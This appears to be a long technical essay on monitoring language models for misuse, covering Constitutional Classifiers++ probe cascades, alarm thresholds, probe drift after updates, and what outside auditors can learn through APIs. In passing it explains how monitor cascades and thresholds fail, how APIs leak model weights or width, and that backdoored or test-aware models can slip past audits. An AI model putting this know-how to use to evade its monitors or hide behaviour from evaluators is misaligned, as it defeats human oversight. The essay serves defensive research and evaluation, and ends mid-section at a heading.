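In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of text monitors that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checked the prompt and the other the reply. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.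 They also increased compute by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two monitors with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt, because some harmful exchanges look innocent when a monitor sees only one half. This took 50 percent more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one read only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model writing the reply.

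In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the software combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The probe and classifier scores are both taken before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, so the reply would continue if the threshold were zero. The probe's own threshold can be loose, as McKenzie and colleagues suggested for a first stage.

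The team tested the system for a month, starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored live traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent, which it would refuse if blocking were turned on.

### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary probe training to deal with this. The first, similar to a rolling-window probe, averages the score over the latest 16 tokens:

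z̄(t) = (1/16) Σ z(t − k), with k running from 0 to 15

If one harmless token scores 12 and the 15 before it each score −1, the 16-token average is only −0.19, whereas 16 tokens that each score 2 average 2. In live use, the software replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number per exchange.

The second change is to the loss. A harmful exchange often has a harmless beginning, and the usual loss would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. The team therefore gave each token a weight that rises with its score:

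loss = Σ w(t) ℓ(t), where w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(j))

Here ℓ(t) is the usual probe loss at token t. Suppose the smoothed scores at four points in a harmful exchange are −3, −3, −3 and 4. The plain average of the losses is 2.29, and nearly all of it comes from the three low scores. The weighted loss is only 0.03, because the last point gets more than 99 percent of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores give a weighted loss of 4.01, compared with a plain average of 1.04. This larger loss for a confident false alarm is useful in training a live monitor, because one such mistake is enough to interrupt a good reply.

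The team tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining both worked best. Using activations from every layer also helped, bringing the share down to about 1.4 percent. For the 70-billion-weight example model, a probe on all 80 layers would take about 1.3 million operations per token, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the model takes.

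### Savings and test results

The table compares the systems. A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to separate monitors | Serious breaches found | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply monitors | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
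| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, and the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate monitors. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

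The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 percent figure comes from the original 2025 study. The team's own version of the separate monitors flagged 0.073 percent of production traffic, and measured against that rate, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems flagged less traffic than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did.

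Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious breach. None of their attacks worked on all eight questions. The ranking in the table is uncertain because there were so few breaches. One breach in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the separate monitors. Testers in the bounty programme also found no attack on the two-classifier cascade that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme later did. The evidence for lower compute is therefore stronger than the evidence for better protection.

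Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe's and Haiku classifier's mistakes overlapped less. This is a practical reason to combine a probe with a text classifier, whether or not the activations contain anything a better text classifier would miss.

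### The experiments that came before

The idea of using a probe this way came from 2025 experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They looked for monitors that could detect prompts about biological weapons with little extra compute by reusing computations from a Claude 3 model. One approach used linear probes. Another retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and shared all the earlier layers with the original model.

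| Monitor | Illustrative compute, relative to the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below a text classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a text classifier costing 25% |

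The compute figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. As the first stage of a cascade, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was more accurate, but the probe was the better choice when the whole cascade had to use less than 5 percent of the largest classifier's compute.

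The attacks in the test set targeted other classifiers, so nobody in these experiments had tried to evade the probes. The paper warned that a cascade could make attacks easier, because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one. Later testing of Constitutional Classifiers++ addressed this concern.

### What a cascade costs

The expected cost of a cascade with two stages is

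C = c₁ + f c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Harmful exchanges are so rare that f depends almost entirely on how often the first stage flags harmless ones.

Anthropic's figures fit this formula well. In its cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller used about a third as much compute as the larger and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of it, as the paper reports. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic reduces the total to 0.055, about an eighth as much, which also matches the paper. After that, the developer can reduce compute much further only by escalating fewer exchanges or using a more efficient second stage.

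The same formula shows when a backward pass would fit within a developer's compute budget as the second stage. If the budget is 1 percent of the compute for serving the model, the highest escalation rate that fits is 0.01/c₂. The table uses the example model, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. Its first row is a rough estimate from Anthropic's overall figures, and the other rows include a separate forward pass.

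| Second stage | Compute, relative to serving | Escalation rate that fits a 1% budget | Added compute at 5.5% escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-sized text classifier | 0.18 | 5.5% | 1% |
| Gradients for the last 8 layers, prompt only | 0.8 | 1.25% | 4.4% |
| Activation gradients in all layers, prompt only | 1.33 | 0.75% | 7.3% |
| All gradients, prompt only | 2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| All gradients, whole exchange | 3 | 0.33% | 16.5% |

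At Anthropic's escalation rate, running a full backward pass over each escalated prompt would add about 11 percent to compute. This is half the overhead of the 2025 classifiers but about 11 times that of the new system. A service with a million prompts a day would use fewer than two A100s on average for these passes. The developer could send escalated prompts to a separate copy of the model, so the main servers wouldn't need software that supports backward passes.

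A backward pass would be easier to justify as a third stage. If it ran only on the 0.05 percent of exchanges that Anthropic's system flags, even the most compute-intensive version in the table would add 0.15 percent more compute. But it would also have to improve the decision, and the evidence that it would is weak. Gradient signatures flagged most ordinary conversations at the threshold that had worked on synthetic ones, and no study has tested them on cases already flagged by a probe and a good text classifier.

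### Text monitors on long agent transcripts

Text monitors become more expensive when an agent works for a long time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that a monitor that rereads the whole history at every message has a reading cost that grows with the square of the number of messages. For a transcript of 72 messages with 500 tokens each, reading every message once takes 36,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far at each message takes

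500 × 72 × 73 / 2 = 1,314,000 tokens,

or about 36 times as many. In practice the gap is smaller, because a monitor can check only the agent's own messages. It can also cache its keys and values for text it has already processed, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Reading the history improves detection. Pramod and colleagues had one model judge an agent's latest action from either the current message alone or the message with the full history. At false positive rates of up to 10 percent, the history raised detection from 78 to 94 percent for harmful tasks spread over several requests, and from 82 to nearly 100 percent for prompt injections.

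A probe on the agent's own activations does not require rereading earlier messages, because attention has already mixed information from them into each new activation. A developer could therefore run a probe throughout and call a full-history text monitor only when the probe's score rises. Pramod and colleagues tested only text monitors, so it is not known how many of these attacks a probe would catch.

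### Getting activations out of the server

A probe adds very little delay if it runs on the same GPU as the model. In tests on six models with up to 70 billion weights, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured less than 0.7 milliseconds to extract activations from every layer at the last prompt token and run a linear probe. Running a separate guard model before the main one takes longer. In tests with a 3-billion-weight model, *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that its slowest probe was more than twice as fast as a pipeline with the smallest guard model. The probes needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of memory in total, compared with 8.0 to 22.8 GB for the pipelines. A developer could reduce the delay from a guard model by running it in parallel with the main model, but it would still need the extra memory.

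Copying activations to the computer's main memory, for storage or for a monitor that runs elsewhere, is harder. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built DMI-Lib to do this while the GPU keeps working. DMI-Lib slowed offline processing by 0.4 to 6.8 percent and moderate live traffic by about 6 percent. PyTorch's standard hooks, which interrupt the model to copy each activation, slowed offline processing by 34 to 60 percent. With an early version of the vLLM Hook plug-in, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without it, even at one request per second.

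DMI-Lib still has to send everything it captures through the connection between the GPU and main memory. When Yu, Xiong and colleagues captured data at 325 points, including attention scores, processing took about seven to eight times as long. Skipping some requests reduced one such slowdown from 692 to 56 percent. Skipping may be acceptable for research, but a safety monitor that skips requests when the server is busy leaves some users unmonitored.

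Activations also take up a lot of storage. For one exchange of 1,500 tokens on the example model, the text takes up a few kilobytes, while the activations take up about 25 megabytes for a single layer and about 2 GB for all 80 layers, at two bytes per number. A million exchanges a day would produce 25 terabytes of activations from the single layer. Since monitors trained on replayed activations performed almost the same as monitors trained during the live run, most developers would do better to store the exact tokens and the model version and recompute the activations when they need them.

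### Alarm thresholds on new data

A developer sets a monitor's threshold on one collection of text and then uses it on another. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested this on an agent that reads tool results containing planted instructions. The monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instructions. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10 percent of harmless cases gave them in 18.7 percent for a probe, 20.0 percent for a text monitor, and 20.0 percent for the two combined, so the problem was not specific to activations.

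Another probe in the study had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm limit it detected none of the 38 harmful cases. The sample was small, with one 7-billion-parameter model and 75 harmless cases. The probes stayed within their false-alarm limits in two of Gao's other tests, on high-stakes messages and refusals. Anthropic set its thresholds to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of conversations, and the three text-only systems also stayed below that rate in production.

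Repeated checks can quickly push the false-alarm rate for a task above the allowed limit. If each check of a harmless task has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40 percent for 10 checks and 64 percent for 20. Developers of agent monitors therefore need to set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for a whole task, because a single false alarm can stop the task halfway.

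Developers also need enough harmless examples to set the threshold. If a developer collects n independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, the chance that the true false positive rate is above 5 percent is 0.95ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent only when n reaches 59. For a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, the same calculation requires about 6,000 tasks. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent examples, and the bound applies to live traffic only if that traffic resembles the sample.

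### Compact rules

A service may need separate monitors for many kinds of harm. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, replace a probe's long list of coefficients with a short logical rule. They start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into thousands of features like those in attribution graphs. GateWatch records whether each chosen feature is on or off and combines a few of them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. A rule for spam might require a feature for special offers to be on and one for personal names to be off.

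On 24 classification tasks, GateWatch's rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations. They were 80.5 percent accurate, compared with 81.7 percent for a probe that used all 16,384 features of one layer and 83.8 percent for the best probe on raw activations. The rules could use every layer and token, while the probes used only the last token in one layer. When the rules were also limited to the last token in one layer, they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than the full-feature probe.

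Each rule takes up about 26 kilobytes. When Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of them at once inside vLLM, the server kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed. A person can also read a rule and notice that it depends on a superficial clue, such as the word "emergency" in the food-delivery message. But the feature names are generated automatically and are sometimes vague or wrong. The rules did worst on tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, where they trailed the full-feature probe by 5.6 points. The tests used ordinary tasks such as detecting spam and judging sentiment, so they show that the rules run efficiently but provide little evidence of accuracy on unsafe behaviour. At 80 percent accuracy, a rule like this could help sort traffic but should not be used to block users.

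### When the model changes

A probe can stop working when the developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2 percent of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA and related methods, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases, and about one probe in seven ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

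The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Large drops occurred in 57 percent of cases when the target was personal information, but in only 8 percent when the probe separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. Duan built that second probe from XSTest, which Tsatsos also used to train the probes that survived fine-tuning almost unchanged, so the two studies are consistent. AUROC can also hide the damage. The median harmfulness probe lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

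A developer with labelled examples can run them through the new model and train a new probe. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old ones. The old probe then scores the converted activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained only half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Duan recommends rechecking every monitor after any fine-tuning. The developer would need to check the threshold as well.

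Probes are harder to move to an unrelated model, whose activations may have a different length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) addresses this with a fixed set of 300 to 600 anchor texts. For each new text, the method measures the angle between its activations and those of every anchor. This produces a list of angles with the same length and order in every model, so a probe trained on one model's list can score another's.

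On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the original AUROC above chance. On two safety datasets, their AUROCs were 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for probes trained on the target model. Transfer to other model families was less reliable. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROCs were 0.58 and 0.67, though the first is very uncertain because the model gave few unsafe answers. Losses were also larger at a fixed false positive rate of 10 percent. A developer could use a transferred probe temporarily while collecting labels for the new model, but it would be risky as a permanent replacement.

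### Companies that build on another firm's API

Many companies that offer AI products send their users' requests to a model on another firm's servers. They cannot add a probe, because the API returns text and sometimes log-probabilities, while the activations stay on the provider's GPUs. Tools such as the plug-in in *vLLM Hook v1* work only for whoever runs the serving software. Bakker and Louizos' method for transferring a probe to a new model with anchor texts doesn't help either, since it requires that model's activations. A backward pass requires even more access, because it also needs the weights.

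Such a company can run a text monitor on its own traffic. It could also run the conversations through an open-weight model and apply a probe to that model's activations, but this would in effect be another text monitor, and probably a more expensive one.

A model provider could train a probe on a customer's labelled examples, run it on the provider's own servers, and return a risk score with each reply without revealing the activations. The customer would still have to set a threshold using its own traffic. The provider could retrain the probe whenever it updated the model, but it would have to announce each update so that the customer could recheck the threshold. A company that wants full control over the monitor has to run an open-weight model itself.

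## What an outside evaluator can measure through an API

Outside evaluators, such as safety institutes and academic groups, often test a model through the same kind of API that customers use. With text-only access, they cannot run a probe or a backward pass on the model, but they have more time than a live monitor. They can send the same prompt hundreds of times, change one sentence and send it again, or run the transcript through a different model.

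### Replacing each signal

An evaluator who can't probe the tested model can replay its transcripts through an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model with 7 to 9 billion weights would answer it correctly. Activations from a different model usually worked about as well as the model's own. One reason is that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. Where they differed, probes on the model's own activations did about 5 percent better on facts and no better on maths. A replay can therefore show which questions are hard, but it misses some factual knowledge specific to the tested model.

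Replays also work well for tracing where the content of a reply came from. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that estimates which inputs to an application flow into a model's output. In its tests, each of four models was treated as closed in turn, and the other three processed its recorded calls. The results ranged from 4.2 points worse to 3.2 points better than those from the closed model's own internals, averaging 0.4 points worse. Much of the evidence is in the text, where a second model can find it.

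To get a gradient signature, an evaluator could run GradSafe on a separate open-weight chat model. The score would depend on the open-weight model's safety training, so it would help classify the prompt but not show how the tested model handles it. Sampling the tested model's replies and counting refusals, as Gradient Cuff does in its first step, measures this more directly.

An evaluator with only API access can replace gradient attribution with a simple test, deleting part of the prompt and checking whether the reply changes. Influence estimates have no good replacement, because an evaluator without the training data has no examples to rank. Using a ranking from an open-weight model would be risky, since the most influential examples differed even between models trained on the same data.

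### What log-probabilities add

Some APIs return log-probabilities for the likeliest tokens, which gives an evaluator a narrow view of the last layer. If z is the final activation and u(t) is the output matrix's vector for token t, then ln p(t) = zᵀu(t) − C, where C is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes C:

ln p(yes) − ln p(no) = zᵀ(u(yes) − u(no))

This log-odds score has the same form as a linear probe on the last layer, except that the model's output matrix fixes the direction, whereas a probe's builder can choose any direction in any layer. An evaluator can get a precise score by asking the model a yes-or-no question, but the score reflects only what affects the choice between "yes" and "no".

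Log-probabilities also let an evaluator run deletion tests with far fewer queries. If the log-odds of "yes" are 2.0 with a sentence and 0.5 without it, the sentence contributed 1.5. Testing every sentence in a 40-sentence prompt takes 41 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. Without log-probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate each probability from repeated samples. If the model answers "yes" about half the time, it takes about 800 samples of each version, or 32,800 in all, for a change of 5 percentage points to be twice its standard error.

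Running the deletions on an open-weight model would be easier still, but the results would apply to a closed model only if both depend on the same sentences. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured agreement by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that another's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the models' log-odds, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for those of deleting single words.

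Two models can thus give the same answer for different reasons. However, the gap between the medians for log-odds and deletions is partly an artefact, because much of the agreement in log-odds comes from both models getting the answer right. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for deletions.

An evaluator can also identify when an open model is a reliable guide. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence by word overlap was right 63 percent of the time, and chance was 29 percent. On the other prompts, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47 percent of the time. Attention scores were very similar across the open models but explained less than 1 percent of the variation in deletion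 effects.

None of the log-probability methods worked on the Claude and GPT-5 families, which Chlenski and colleagues excluded because their APIs returned no log-probabilities.

### Estimating gradients from queries

In principle, anyone who can query a function can estimate its gradient. The standard method, finite differences, changes one input at a time by a small amount ν and measures the effect:

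∂F/∂x(j) ≈ [F(x + νe(j)) − F(x)] / ν

Here e(j) is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. As *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) notes, a function of d variables takes d + 1 evaluations. For the 70-billion-weight example model and one prompt of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

| | Gradient for the input embeddings | Gradient for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 8.2 million | 70 billion |
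| Tokens processed | 8.2 billion | 70 trillion |
| Time at 1,000 queries a second | 2.3 hours | 2.2 years |
| Price at $1 per million tokens | $8,200 | $70 million |
| Operations, relative to one forward and backward pass | 2.7 million times | 23 billion times |

Even these figures assume access that ordinary APIs don't give, because a user can change only the tokens, not the embeddings or weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) calls finite differences intractable for this reason, and adds that APIs return numbers with limited precision. If a tiny change in the input moves a log-probability by 0.00001 and the API rounds to four decimal places, the estimated gradient is zero.

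Changing all the variables at once in random directions still requires many queries. With m random directions and d variables, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about √(m/(m + d)). For the 8.2 million embedding entries, 100 directions give a similarity of 0.0035, which is too low to be useful. Using 8.2 million directions gives 0.71, while finite differences with the same number of queries would be nearly exact. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) also found finite differences much more efficient. Gradient Cuff can use just ten directions because it needs only a rough estimate of the gradient's length, not its direction.

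### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. An evaluator uploads examples, and the provider's software runs backward passes on them to compute gradients and update the weights. The evaluator can then query the fine-tuned model but never receives the gradients.

The evaluator can still work out something about the gradients by comparing the model before and after. If training takes one small step of size η on an example z, a behaviour φ changes by about

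Δφ = −η ∇φᵀ∇ℓ(z).

Apart from the factor η, this is the influence formula without the curvature. If η is 10⁻⁵ and the log-probability of a harmful reply rises by 0.02, the influence is about 2,000. The positive sign means that training on z makes the harmful reply more likely.

Each fine-tuning job gives the evaluator one number, so ranking a million examples would take a million jobs. A single backward pass gives 70 billion numbers. The formula also fails if the provider takes many steps or uses an optimiser that rescales the gradient. The evaluator learns only about the examples it uploads, not about the developer's own training data.

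Fine-tuning is more useful for finding abilities that a model normally hides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model gives detailed, correct instructions for a weapon after training on a few unrelated harmful examples, it must have had most of that knowledge already. Such a result shows what a thief or a malicious customer could get from the model, but not whether the deployed version would give the same answer. Failing to elicit an ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because other examples or more training might have worked.

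### Interfaces short of handing over the weights

The most flexible interface lets an auditor run any computation on the model but not copy its weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

| Interface | Probe scores | Gradient signatures and attribution | Influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| API that returns activations | Yes | No | No |
| API that returns only a probe's score | Yes | No | No |
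| Evaluator's code on the developer's systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the training data |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the training data |

An API that returns activations lets the evaluator train its own probes and choose what to look for. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric as tools that already support detailed study of large models. The developer's main worry is that the returned activations could reveal the model's design.

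Carlini and colleagues showed that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's width. The model's last matrix turns an activation of width h into a score for every token in a much larger vocabulary. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would lie on the same plane, so any third list would be a combination of two independent ones. For a real model, an attacker collects more than h lists and counts how many are independent, which gives the width.

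For under $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They could determine the matrix only up to a change of coordinates, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how the last normalisation step narrows that uncertainty. The APIs returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but users could get the others by raising the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The final matrix is a small part of a model, and would hold less than 0.4 percent of the example model's weights with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

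An activation API reveals the model's width, which is the length of each vector. If it returns both the input x and the output y of the same weight matrix W, a caller with enough pairs can also solve for W, because y = Wx. For a width of 8,192, it takes 8,192 linearly independent pairs to determine W exactly, and six exchanges of 1,500 tokens would provide enough. Returning one vector per token from a single layer avoids this problem and still supports most probes.

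An API that returns only a probe's score can still reveal the full activation if the evaluator chooses the probes. The score is wᵀx, where w is the probe's coefficients and x is the activation. If the evaluator can submit any w, it can set one coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0, and the score is then one entry of x. Repeating this for each of the 8,192 entries recovers the whole vector. The developer therefore has to limit the number of probes or train them itself on examples from the evaluator. A score is also the hardest result to check. The evaluator can hold back labelled cases and test whether the scores separate them, but the developer could pass that test by using a text classifier instead of a probe.

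An evaluator can measure every signal if its code runs on the developer's systems. Casper and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the evaluator develops its tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. The developer can limit theft by limiting the size of the results. The example model's weights take up 140 GB, so an evaluator that could take out one megabyte per report would need 140,000 reports to copy them. But one megabyte can easily hold a system prompt or a description of the architecture, so the developer would also have to review the code and its output. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a request and have someone else settle the dispute.

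A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operators. It can keep a model's weights secret from the evaluator and the test prompts secret from the developer. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising option for keeping such inputs private, but wrote that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. They also listed side-channel attacks as a risk, in which a highly skilled attacker infers secrets from a chip's timing or power use. They considered homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, far from ready for modern language models.

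### Checking which model produced the numbers

An evaluator also needs to know that its results come from the model the public uses. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include several language models and processing before and after them. A probe score from one of those models might be weak evidence about the service as a whole.

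Tlaie and Farrell recommend cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the weights file. If the developer computes the hash, the evaluator still has to trust the developer. An enclave can remove that problem because its chip signs a hash of what it loaded, but the hash covers only the model inside the enclave, and the public service might run a different one.

An evaluator can check whether the audited model is the same as the public one by sending both the same prompts and comparing the log-probabilities, which should match apart from small rounding differences if the models are the same. If the public API returns only text, the evaluator can compare how often different replies appear, but this test is weaker and takes many more queries. Either comparison should happen at unannounced times, since a developer can replace the public model after the audit.

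### RUSI's ratings of security risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, tried to map the risks of each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates a risk as high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are some of the ratings:

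| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

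The matrix shows that text-only access also carries risks. With enough queries, a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers. The matrix is less helpful for deciding whether to offer an activation API, because its row for reading internals combines activations with weights. The high rating for theft refers to copying the weights directly, which isn't possible through an API that returns one layer's activations. The report places gradients in the deepest level of access but doesn't rate them separately.

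Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with more evidence. They recommend controls that would fit the interfaces above well: API endpoints limited to one evaluation task, enclaves, logs of every session and credentials that expire automatically. Google, which develops this kind of model, supported the project.

### Can a text-only audit rule out a hidden risk?

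Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Applied to internal signals, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some risks show only inside the model.
2. Detecting them requires activations or gradients.
3. APIs withhold activations and gradients.
4. No substitute is good enough.
5. A text-only audit therefore cannot rule those risks out.

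A risk that matters will eventually affect a model's answers or actions, so it won't show only inside the model. The difficulty is finding an input that reveals it. If only one particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 triggers a backdoor, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. Testing can also miss ordinary failures. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that would be 300 failures a day. The 0.03 percent limit also assumes that the model behaves the same on test prompts as on real ones, and a model that recognises tests may not.

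Internal access gives evaluators limited help in finding inputs that cause failures. A probe's result depends on the input, so if nobody enters a backdoor's trigger, the activations may look normal. Gradients are more useful because they can guide the search, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder for text than for images. Auditors with enough access can also alter activations directly until the model misbehaves. This can expose weaknesses that no tested prompt reached, but some of the altered activations may not correspond to any prompt a user could write.

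An evaluator doesn't need a model's internals to test whether it panders to a user's politics. Text-only access is enough to ask the same question with each political view stated and compare the answers. This is practical for an evaluator, though not for a live monitor, which would have to rerun every conversation. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently. But a capable model almost certainly registers a stated political view, so the classifier would nearly always succeed, and its success would not show whether the answers change. For this kind of risk, Oldfield and colleagues found only a small gain from original activations.

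Developers choose to withhold activations and gradients from most commercial APIs. They could provide both through the interfaces above, and anyone can compute them for open-weight models. The current restriction is therefore not a permanent limit on outside audits, and developers should offer more access.

Substitutes for a model's own gradients are better at finding problems than at showing that none exist. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on open-weight models. An evaluator can thus find serious weaknesses without gradients from the tested model. If attacks found this way fail, a search with the model's own gradients might still succeed.

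An audit through an API can't rule out backdoors or models that behave differently in tests. A white-box audit can't rule them out either, because nobody can yet explain everything a large model computes. Casper and colleagues accordingly call white-box access necessary but not sufficient for rigour. Their more modest claim, that such access allows substantially more scrutiny, is easier to defend. On that claim, the case for white-box access depends on whether the added scrutiny outweighs the cost and the security risk for each kind of test.

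On security, Casper and colleagues reply that developers already trust employees with the same secrets, and that employees may be more likely than auditors to take them to a competitor because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Confidentiality agreements and secure rooms could hold auditors to a similar standard. This is a good answer to the fear that an auditor will steal the model, but it does less to address outsiders who steal an auditor's login, a risk that RUSI rates as medium in its matrix both for queries and for reading internals.

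## What access outside evaluators are given

Unless a model's weights are public, outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to compute internal signals. In the European Union, some developers have formally committed to cooperate. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", for example by making biological weapons easier to build or by escaping human control. Companies can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they meet these duties. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to request access to models and recall them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

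### Activations and gradients in the EU Code

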